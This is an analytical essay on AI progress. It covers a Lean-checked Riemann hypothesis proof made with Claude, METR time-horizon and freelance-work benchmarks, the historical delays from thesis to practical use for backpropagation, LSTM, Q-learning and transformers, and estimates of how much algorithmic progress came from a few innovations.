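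Eliminating forgetting entirely would provide only part of growth, which also involves reorganising old knowledge. Most experiments on continual learning test only whether a model has added facts or skills and kept the old ones. A system could pass all of these tests by storing each new lesson separately, without ever detecting that two lessons are the same.

### Symbolic reasoning

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted entirely of Lean code and came without a paper, though *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page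 note that accompanied it.

Lean is a language for writing proofs in which every step has an exact form. A small program called the kernel checks by fixed rules that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It might write the numbers as 2m and 2n and propose that their sum equals 2(m + n). The kernel accepts this because it follows from the rules of arithmetic. If the model proposed 2mn instead, Lean would return an error and the model could try again.

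At any point in a proof, an enormous number of steps are legal but almost all of them lead nowhere, so the network predicts which are worth trying. The checker doesn't guide the search, but it rejects any invalid step, however plausible. Engineers can also use the checker in training, by rewarding the model for proofs that pass. That may be one reason Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the recent acceleration in AI concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

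The proof filled about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and checking is essential at this length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 1,484,729 declarations, such as definitions and intermediate results, that the theorems depend on. Without a checker, an author would need an error rate below about one in two million declarations to have an even chance of getting them all right.

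Lean's users certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they established four things:

- The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, thanks to a project that Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, and experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it.
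- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported getting the same result.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming ordinary set theory.

A computer can do most of this, but people had to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. They also had the proof before they had an explanation of it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses without proving them. A version of the Lean proof posted three days later was about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original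 length.

This result gives some support both to those who wanted to combine neural networks with symbols and to those who thought learning would be enough. The proof depends directly on Mathlib, which people built over years and which is the kind of database that Marcus said AI lacked. What happened also resembles Chollet's plan to have a network make guesses and an exact procedure check them.

On the other hand, computers have checked formal proofs since the late 1960s, and for decades that produced nothing like this. The new part is the network, which learned to write formal mathematics without engineers building rules of logic into it. Mathematicians also use Lean to check their work, and that doesn't mean their brains lack symbolic reasoning. Settling the argument would require finding out how much of the proof Claude could have produced without Lean's error messages. If it could have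 produced very little, the combination of Claude and Lean deserves most of the credit.

Cao's company is building symbols into the system itself, but here a language model used a symbolic program as a tool, so combining the two did not require a new architecture. This suggests that integrating them may not take decades, at least for problems that can be stated exactly.

Most problems can't be stated exactly enough for proof-checking software to verify the reasoning. A lawyer who asks whether a contract allows a late delivery has to decide what "reasonable notice" means before applying any rule, and the software can't check that decision. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in one of METR's latest tests. AI is now good at drawing conclusions from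 exact statements, but turning an untidy question into such statements still depends on judgement.

### Autonomy

An AI can carry out a long task autonomously without deciding for itself which task to do. Researchers have much better measurements of the first kind of autonomy than the second.

#### Carrying out long tasks

METR gives skilled people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time people need as a measure of difficulty. It then fits a curve that relates this time, t, to an agent's chance of success:

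P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

H is the agent's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the agent has a one-half chance of success. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase every year.

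Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days for a person. The agent may finish much sooner, so the figure doesn't show that it can keep track of a project for weeks. It also refers to a 50% success rate, and few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. With β set at 1 as an illustration, the same agent would manage these lengths at higher rates:

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
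|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes |

If the trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, and the 8,000 hours of a four-year dissertation in about 30 months. However, nobody can grade a dissertation automatically, and METR's curve is weak evidence about work without a checkable answer.

The measurements are also less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the present rate, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so an error in the level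 would affect estimated dates much less than an error in the trend.

The early part of the trend may overstate AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, each doubling was about equally hard, so progress since the horizon passed half an hour is the better guide.

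A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. He calculates that the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success by September, while the companies' figures imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. When he compares the same models on both sides, the gap shrinks only to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

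Some of it may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, an AI has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If a fifth are impossible, even an AI that completes all the others reaches only 80%. Naam's comparison also relies on estimating horizons from another capability score. Still, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI fits his general conclusion that untidy work is much harder for AI than benchmark tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

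*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

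In October 2025 the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects, or about six. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

This is a large change for thirteen months, and it covers drawing, sound and design as well as code. But an agent with METR's 27-hour horizon and a β of 1 should succeed at 70% of tasks that take 11.5 hours. The lower score on the index suggests that freelance projects are harder for AI than checkable software tasks of the same length, or that clients' standards are stricter. A client would also have to inspect every result to find the 59% that fall short, which would reduce the saving.

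Robots are much further behind. METR's tasks and the freelance projects involve only computer work, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left physical skills out of their score. An agent may be able to draw plans for a new kitchen, but Brooks has yet to see a robot that can find its way around almost any home.

#### Choosing what to do

People chose the problems behind the most famous mathematical results of 2026. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Tristan Buckmaster had described related progress with Alpöge a few hours earlier, and that their work followed a programme begun by Diego Córdoba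 and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

AI has had more of a role in choosing the approach. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the work until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". To overtake an expert on one of the hardest problems in mathematics, Claude must have been choosing smaller problems itself throughout, because someone has to think of each lemma in a long proof. But choosing a useful lemma is easier to learn than choosing a research topic, because the finished proof shows whether the lemma helped.

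Many projects keep this division of labour on purpose. According to Lean's website, people write the roadmaps for Tau Ceti, which extends Lean's library, while AI systems write and review the code. At OpenAI, people also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. These arrangements show what people are willing to delegate, which may be less than what the systems could do.

METR has more directly tested AI's judgement about what is worth doing, by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers did not consider any of them useful. This is the best available evidence that AI still lacks such judgement. It would be stronger if the same researchers had also scored proposals from people, without knowing who wrote them, since most human proposals may not be useful either.

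It is unclear whether better judgement needs a new idea. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check an answer within minutes. A choice of research topic may take years to prove good or bad, and by then many other things have affected the outcome. Companies could use decades of past research to train models to predict which papers other scientists will build on. That would teach a model what the field has valued, which is useful but might lead it to underrate the unusual idea that turns out to matter most.

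### Which abilities still need a new idea

Symbolic reasoning no longer needs a breakthrough wherever a problem can be stated exactly. The method works, and further progress will come from larger libraries, better training and lower costs. Memory, in the sense of keeping records and using them, is also mostly an engineering problem now. The evidence for this is weaker than for symbolic reasoning, because nobody has repeated the 2025 memory tests at the project's scale with current models.

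Carrying out long tasks is also an engineering problem. Agents have gone from an hour to 27 hours and from 2.5% to 41.3% without any announced replacement for the language model. They are still unreliable, but they have been getting more reliable for years with the same methods.

Growth is the best candidate for a missing breakthrough. Several methods reduce forgetting in experiments, so the idea may already exist and only need scaling up. But none has yet produced a general system that learns from its own work for years and reorganises what it knows. The other candidate is choosing worthwhile problems, though so few people have tested whether AI can do this that the gap may be smaller than it looks.

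If only growth needs a new idea, and new ideas take ten years on average, as in Marcus's example, the expected wait at the past rate of research is ten years. If choosing problems also needs a new idea, the expected wait is 15 years if researchers can search for both at once and 20 if they must find one before starting on the other. Choosing problems may depend on growth, because scientists learn which problems are worth their time partly by spending years on bad ones, and a system that can't retain what it learns from its own work can't do the same.

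## Whether past advances came from single works or from communities

If growth does need a new idea, the wait includes both finding it and turning it into a working system. Several methods behind today's AI each began in a single student's thesis, and most of those then took more than twenty years to produce practical results.

### Backpropagation

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, backward from the output. Training then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

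Backpropagation is fast because a single backward pass covers all the weights. The program in an early machine of Marvin Minsky's changed one setting at a time to see what happened. A famous network from the 1980s had 18,629 weights, so training it that way would take 18,629 trials for every step.

Control theorists had a close relative of backpropagation in the 1950s. In 1970 a Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, described backpropagation itself in his master's thesis as a way to analyse how rounding errors build up in long calculations. This was apparently the first explicit and efficient version, according to *Who invented backpropagation?*, though Linnainmaa did not apply it to neural networks. He wrote the thesis in Finnish and never published it, and hardly anyone cited it before the 2010s, according to the online history *backstory of backpropagation*.

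Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation for neural networks at Harvard around 1971. His thesis committee doubted that it would work and told him to find a patron. Marvin Minsky turned him down. Backpropagation needs neurons with a smooth output, and Minsky said everybody knew that real neurons send only ones and zeros, so nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. Another researcher told Werbos that his work was either wrong or already done. When he simplified it, the committee agreed that it would work but called it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He got his degree in 1974 by applying the method to a political scientist's forecasting model, which ten earlier graduate students had failed to get working.

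The psychologist David Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation in 1982, without knowing about Werbos's earlier work. Geoffrey Hinton told him why he thought it would fail and spent more than a year on a rival method. When that disappointed him, Hinton asked the ten students in his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation. None of them would, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on the method in 1986 that made it widely known.

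Until 1986 the main obstacle was acceptance, though the computers of 1970 were probably also too slow, as Minsky later said. After 1986 the obstacles were data and computing power. The US National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) dates commercial fraud detection with neural networks to 1990 and the reading of handwritten postal addresses to 1997. Success across many fields came only after 2012, which was 42 years after Linnainmaa's thesis, 38 after Werbos's dissertation and 26 after the 1986 paper.

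### Long short-term memory

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. In his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich, Sepp Hochreiter explained why such networks learn so little from long sequences. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by some factor at each step back through the sequence. If the factor is 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the signal remains after 100 steps, so the network learns almost nothing about the distant past. If it is 1.1, the signal becomes nearly 14,000 times as large, and the network becomes unstable.

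In 1997 Hochreiter and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published a remedy called long short-term memory. It adds memory cells whose contents are multiplied by exactly 1 at each step, so the signal neither fades nor explodes. Small learned "gates" control what enters and leaves each cell. In 2000 Schmidhuber's group added a gate that lets a cell discard its contents.

Google adopted these networks for voice search in 2015, about 24 years after the thesis and 18 after the paper, and for its translation service in 2016. The thesis had identified the problem, but researchers still needed a solution, and then large collections of speech and text and chips fast enough to train the networks on them.

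### Q-learning

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 Cambridge dissertation. It lets a system learn from rewards without a model of its surroundings. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward it can expect in the long run if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

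Here max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best next action, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best next action is worth 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The new target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the estimate moves halfway there, to 7.

The original method stores these values in a table with an entry for every situation and action. That works for a small maze but not for a video game, which has far more possible screens than any computer could list. In 2013 DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network that estimated the values from the screen. The same program learned seven Atari games, did better than earlier methods on six, and beat an expert human player on three.

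DeepMind's Atari program appeared in 2013, 24 years after Chris Watkins's dissertation on Q-learning, and it was still a demonstration, not a product. The program also used the convolutional network from Bell Labs, graphics chips, and a set of games that researchers in Alberta had turned into a standard test. Its replay method came from Long-Ji Lin, who developed it during his doctoral work in the early 1990s. The result therefore drew on at least two dissertations and on tools that neither student could have built alone.

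### Image recognition in 2012

*The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, published in American Scientist in the summer of 2012, surveyed the revival of AI through programs that played checkers, translated and answered questions. The successes it described came mostly from search and statistics, and it mentioned neural networks only as one side of an old dispute.

That autumn Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student of Hinton's in Toronto, won the main image-recognition contest with a neural network he had built with Ilya Sutskever. The network's five best guesses missed the correct label about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky had trained it in under a week on two gaming graphics cards.

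His design was a convolutional network. Researchers at Bell Labs had trained a network of this type to recognise images in 1989, and by 1998 the type was being used to read the numbers on cheques. The new network was much larger, with about 60 million weights, so it needed far more examples. They came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li had started in 2007. Li's team paid nearly 50,000 people in 167 countries to sort and label pictures. The contest's training set had about 1.2 million of these pictures.

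"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) has three authors, but it depended on the work of many other people. They included the people who labelled the pictures, the engineers who made graphics chips programmable, and the researchers who had kept working on neural networks while the method was out of fashion. Krizhevsky, then a student, was also necessary, because those people had not solved the problem by 2012 and he put the pieces together in a way that nobody else had.

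### Attention and the transformer

In 2014 the best translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before producing any of the translation, so they translated long sentences poorly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, a student visiting Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, found a way for the network to look back at the original sentence as it translated. For each new word, this method, called attention, scores every source word for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the numbers representing the source words.

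Google's 2016 translation service combined attention, then two years old, with long short-term memory, then about 25 years old counting from Hochreiter's thesis.

Eight Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. It kept attention and dropped the recurrent part. A recurrent network processes words one at a time, while a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips. The transformer also uses connections that let information skip a layer. Frank Rosenblatt drew such connections in his 1962 book on the perceptron, as *backstory of backpropagation* points out.

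The transformer surprised specialists, according to LeCun and Manyika. LeCun had long argued that systems should learn by predicting parts of their own data, but he had expected this to succeed with video, and it succeeded with text instead. By late 2019 Google was using a transformer to interpret search queries.

### Why the recent delays were shorter

| Idea | First work | Decisive result or wide use | Delay | What was missing |
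|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 2012 | 42 years | Acceptance, then data and computing power |
| Q-learning | 1989 | 2013 | 24 years | Networks to replace the table, test games, computing power |
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 | 23 years | Labelled pictures, graphics chips |
| Long short-term memory | 1991 | 2015 | 24 years | A remedy, then data and computing power |
| Attention | 2014 | 2016 | 2 years | Very little |
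| The transformer | 2017 | 2019 | 2 years | Larger training runs |

The delays have become much shorter, and the dates suggest that this is because a shortage of data and computing power eased. The first four ideas appeared over 21 years, but the same shortage held them all up, and their decisive results all came between 2012 and 2015. Attention and the transformer arrived after the shortage had eased. Researchers may also have become quicker to recognise a good idea, but the table would look much the same if they hadn't.

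The table also makes older ideas look slow by comparison, because it can include recent ideas only if they succeeded quickly. An idea from 2014 that needs 24 years to succeed won't do so until 2038, so nobody can include it yet.

LeCun's example of speech recognition, where nearly every mobile system switched to neural networks within eighteen months, covers only the last stage, adoption. By the National Academies' dates, researchers at Carnegie Mellon had a suitable kind of neural network in 1987, and a Google team beat the established methods 22 years later, in 2009. Adoption was even faster in image recognition. LeCun recalls that companies deployed convolutional networks widely within months in 2013, and that cars using them for automatic emergency braking followed within a few years. A new idea for growth could therefore spread within a year or two of a convincing result.

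### Discoveries that several people make

Rumelhart thought that people had discovered backpropagation independently "at least three and maybe more" times. Sociologists have collected such cases for a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will almost certainly put them together.

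In 1961, the American sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 discoveries that more than one person or group had made independently. There were two discoverers in 179 cases, three in 51, and between four and nine in the other 34. Merton still thought great scientists were important, because a genius made many discoveries that would otherwise have taken several other people.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how many discoveries people miss. Suppose the number of independent discoverers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with an average of m per discovery. The ratio of triple discoveries to double ones should then be m/3, and Merton's ratio is 51/179, so m is about 0.85. At that average, 43% of the discoveries within reach have no discoverer, 36% have one, and 21% have several. With twice as many researchers, the share with no discoverer would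 drop to 18%.

This is only a sketch, because historians notice some multiple discoveries more easily than others, and a scientist who hears that a rival has published usually stops working on the problem. But it shows why a long list of multiple discoveries doesn't prove that every discovery is inevitable. It also illustrates how duplicated work keeps twice as many researchers from making twice as much progress.

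Independent discovery is mildly encouraging for autonomous AI. If the missing idea is within reach, its arrival probably doesn't depend on one irreplaceable person, though McCarthy's "stroke of genius" might suggest it does. But discovery may not be enough, since several people had the idea of backpropagation and the field still didn't use it.

### Small teams and large ones

The best-known evidence that small groups produce the new ideas comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The version published in Nature in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million.

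They scored each work by how later works cite it. A paper disrupts its field, on this measure, if later authors cite it without citing the sources it built on. It develops the field if they cite both. The score is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F counts later papers that cite only the new paper, B those that cite both it and its sources, and R those that cite only the sources. It runs from −1, for a paper that only develops earlier work, to 1 for one that completely displaces it.

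Wu and colleagues found that work became steadily less disruptive as teams grew. Between one author and fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. A single author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the most-cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive. The subject explained some of this, since some research, such as work with particle accelerators, needs large teams. But nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for their content. Large teams also often built on earlier work by small teams.

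According to *Maintaining the Heterogeneity in the Organization of Software Engineering Research* (2026), Roy Fielding and his adviser did most of the original work on REST, a set of design principles for web software, and larger teams in universities and companies later refined and standardised it.

However, Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, cast serious doubt on this finding, arguing that it comes largely from the formula. Larger teams list more sources, and a longer list automatically lowers the score. Suppose ten later papers cite only a new paper, five cite both it and its sources, and five cite only the sources. The score is (10 − 5)/20, or 0.25. Now suppose the new paper had listed more sources, and that two of those ten later papers also cite one of the added sources, while 20 other papers cite the added sources but not the new paper.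 The score falls to (8 − 7)/40, or 0.025, although the discovery is the same.

Huang and Xie studied about 47 million papers, in which larger teams scored as less disruptive than smaller ones. When they randomly deleted sources from the larger teams' papers until all team sizes had similar lists of sources, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They then designed a new score that compares a paper with each of its sources separately and averages the results. This score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

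Huang and Xie tested the new score on prize-winning papers and other recognised breakthroughs. Depending on the collection, it ranks a recognised paper above an ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 26% to 79% for the old score and 50% for guessing. They also found that Nobel papers had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades.

Huang and Xie's criticism of the old score is convincing, but the new one may partly measure fame. A paper with a thousand citations will usually do well against a source with only fifty, whether or not it changed the direction of the field. Prize-winning papers are famous, and larger teams get more citations. A few huge collaborations could also raise the average for the Nobel papers. They don't claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive.

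Neither study is a good guide to AI. Wu and colleagues found exceptions to their pattern in engineering and computing, where the main results appear at conferences that their data left out. The number of authors is also a poor measure of how many people a result needed. The AI papers and theses described above have one to eight authors, but none of the people who labelled the photographs used in the 2012 image paper are among its authors.

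### Fields that resist an idea

Werbos had trouble because influential people were sure he was wrong. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested whether leading scientists hold back their fields in general. An earlier version of the paper examined the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists who had died early. After the deaths, their collaborators published much less on those subjects, while other researchers in those specialties published 8.6% more on average. These extra papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from newcomers.

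The study's design is good because early deaths happen almost at random, so the change afterwards is probably due to the scientist's absence. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". But 8.6% is a modest increase, and it doesn't suggest that one person is holding back a lot of revolutionary work in a field. The study also covers only the life sciences, so its findings may not apply to AI.

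Hinton's story also shows that resistance to an idea can come from allies as well as from rivals protecting their position. He wanted neural networks to succeed, but he avoided the answer he had heard from Rumelhart because he found another method more beautiful. Years of argument had not changed his mind, but a weekend of programming did. Hinton's ten students had refused to write such a program because the neurons were unrealistic. A coding agent would not refuse, and could now write it in minutes. If neglected ideas are part of what is missing, quick experiments like this could considerably shorten the wait for autonomous AI.

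### From the laboratory to an industry

The National Academies have charted the delay between computing research and business since 1995. The first chart became known as "tire tracks" for its appearance. It traced the research behind information-technology industries with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to the National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012). The National Academies' *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) called the "long, unpredictable incubation period" one of the chart's most important messages.

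The dates in the 2020 edition show how unpredictable it is:

| Research | Practical use | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert system, 1978 | Configuring orders for DEC computers, 1980 | 2 |
| World Wide Web, 1990 | Netscape browser, 1994 | 4 |
| Differential privacy, 2006 | iPhone software, 2016 | 10 |
| Public-key cryptography, 1976 | Secure web connections, 1995 | 19 |
| Perceptron, 1958 | Commercial fraud detection, 1990 | 32 |
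| Virtual-reality headset, 1968 | New generation of headsets, about 2015 | 47 |

As with the transformer, how long the Web and the headset took to develop depended more on what already existed than on how good the idea was. The Web developed quickly because it ran on a network that researchers had been building since the 1960s, while the headset took longer because it needed better displays, cheaper sensors and lighter parts.

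Mother Jones' *Here's Why It Takes So Long* (2013) reports a rule of thumb that a computing invention takes about 30 years to go from prototype to mass use, with a decade or more in research and another to become a product. Its example is the internet, which went from a first network in 1969 to widespread home use around 2000. By this rule, the self-driving car, which the article dates to 2005, would become common around 2035. The rule has exceptions of two and 47 years, so it is weak support for any particular date, though 2035 may turn out about right.

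The National Academies wanted the charts to show that industry depends on publicly funded research, and people used the first chart in presentations to Congress. Examples with a long period of university work make that case best. In 2020, the Academies concluded that it is hard to predict which research will produce results quickly.

### The dissertations nobody remembers

Every case above is a success, which makes single works look more powerful than they are, because histories rarely cover work that led nowhere. James Evans, one of the researchers behind the team-size study, said in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that "most things are going to fail", and recommended funding many small, unconnected projects, as a venture capitalist would.

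Suppose, for illustration, that one AI dissertation in 500 contains an idea as important as Q-learning. Five such ideas would take about 2,500 dissertations, or 10,000 person-years at four years each. That is more than the 8,000 person-years that Gil and Selman wanted for their national research centres. Whether this work counts as five dissertations or a large community effort depends on whether one includes the dissertations that didn't produce such an idea.

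Important theses are also hard to recognize early. Linnainmaa's was about rounding errors, and Werbos's examiners thought his idea trivial. A funder in 1974 who wanted to support only the important dissertation would probably have chosen a different one.

### What this means for the dispute

Many advances begin with an idea in a single thesis, but a community does most of the work of turning that idea into a capability. People who think a few dissertations would be enough and people who expect a long community effort are therefore both partly right. Which group predicts the date better depends on how much of that work the community has already done. In 1989, a student with the right idea for learning from video-game screens would have had to wait for faster chips and a set of test games, whereas in 2014, a student with a better way to translate sentences had nearly everything he needed.

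The chips and money needed for growth are already available. If one of today's methods for reducing forgetting works when companies try it at full scale, the delay could be closer to the transformer's two years than to backpropagation's 42.

Research on growth may still lack a dataset like ImageNet. Researchers would need records of long stretches of real work and a fair test of whether a system had learned from them. The photographs Li used for ImageNet were already on the internet and only needed sorting. Recording a bookkeeper's year of work for one bakery would take a year, unless the bakery had already kept such a record.

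## How much of the measured progress came from a few innovations

Histories of backpropagation and the transformer show where the ideas came from, but not how much each contributed to later progress. Researchers estimate that contribution from the computing power an idea saves. They train one model with an old method and another with a new one until both perform equally well, then compare how much computing each took. If the old method needed 100 days and the new one needs 20 on the same chips, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of five. A company can then use less computing or, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, use the same amount to train a more capable model.

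### Dividing the credit

These gains multiply. Three independent innovations that each cut the computing tenfold cut it a thousandfold together, so subtraction can't show how much credit each deserves. Researchers compare logarithms instead:

share of progress = log(gain from one innovation) / log(total gain)

An innovation that brings a tenfold gain accounts for one third of a thousandfold total on a logarithmic scale. If the remaining hundredfold came from improvements of 20% each, it would take about 25 of them.

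Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that AI companies frequently find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and every once in a while 10x. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes him in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). On a logarithmic scale, one 10x gain equals nearly 13 gains of 1.2x, so the 1.2x gains contribute more to progress than the 10x gains only if companies find at least 13 of them for each 10x gain.

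The gains from different innovations can also overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several changes to language models one at a time. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old one. Multiplying the gains from separate studies of small improvements will therefore tend to exaggerate what they achieve together.

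### From 22,000-fold to two main changes

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate. The researchers fitted a statistical model to published results for hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, rather than retraining old models, to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger networks and more data. They found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Over the whole period, the gain was about 22,000-fold.

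This method gives a total without showing which innovations produced it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the total by training small transformers, removing one modern component at a time, and measuring how much more computing the model then needed. Most components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two.

They then compared transformers with an older design, long short-term memory networks, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from about 8-fold in their smallest comparison to 29-fold at a more demanding level of performance. They extrapolated it to about 77-fold at the computing levels of 2017, and it was far larger by 2023.

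The other large gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others had advised developers with more computing power to spend most of it on enlarging the network. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed that network size and training text should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the old advice had cost. For a typical notable model of 2023, their reconstruction looks like this:

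| Change | Gain | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Older networks to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360** | **100%** |

The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better training text, or many small innovations that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, might explain the difference. If all of it came from small innovations, the transformer would still account for 59% of the larger total. Part of the difference may also come from an error in the 22,000 figure. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that the earlier method overstates progress by about a factor of ten, because the models with better methods also tended to use more computing power.

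The reconstruction is weakest in its extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a small error in the measured trend becomes a large one at the scale of 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in each direction, the two main changes still accounted for most of the progress. They also admit that nobody has put as much effort into tuning the older networks at large sizes as into tuning transformers, so the transformer's advantage may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

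### Why the gain depends on scale

The prediction error of a language model, above a minimum that no method can remove, falls roughly as a power of the computing, C. Suppose it falls as C^(−α) for the old method and C^(−β) for the new one. The gain from switching is then proportional to

C^(β/α − 1),

where C is the computing spent on the new method. If the exponents are equal, the new method saves the same proportion at every scale. If β is larger, the saving keeps growing. In the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage grew by about 63% a year while the computing used for notable models grew 4.1-fold, so it roughly doubled with every tenfold increase in computing.

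This means a chart of algorithmic progress can keep rising even when nobody has invented anything. If developers had adopted one good transformer design in 2017 and then only built larger versions of it, its measured gain over older networks would have grown every year, while its gain over an ordinary transformer would have stayed the same. Both measurements would be correct, but reading the first as evidence of a steady supply of new ideas would greatly overstate how often they arrive.

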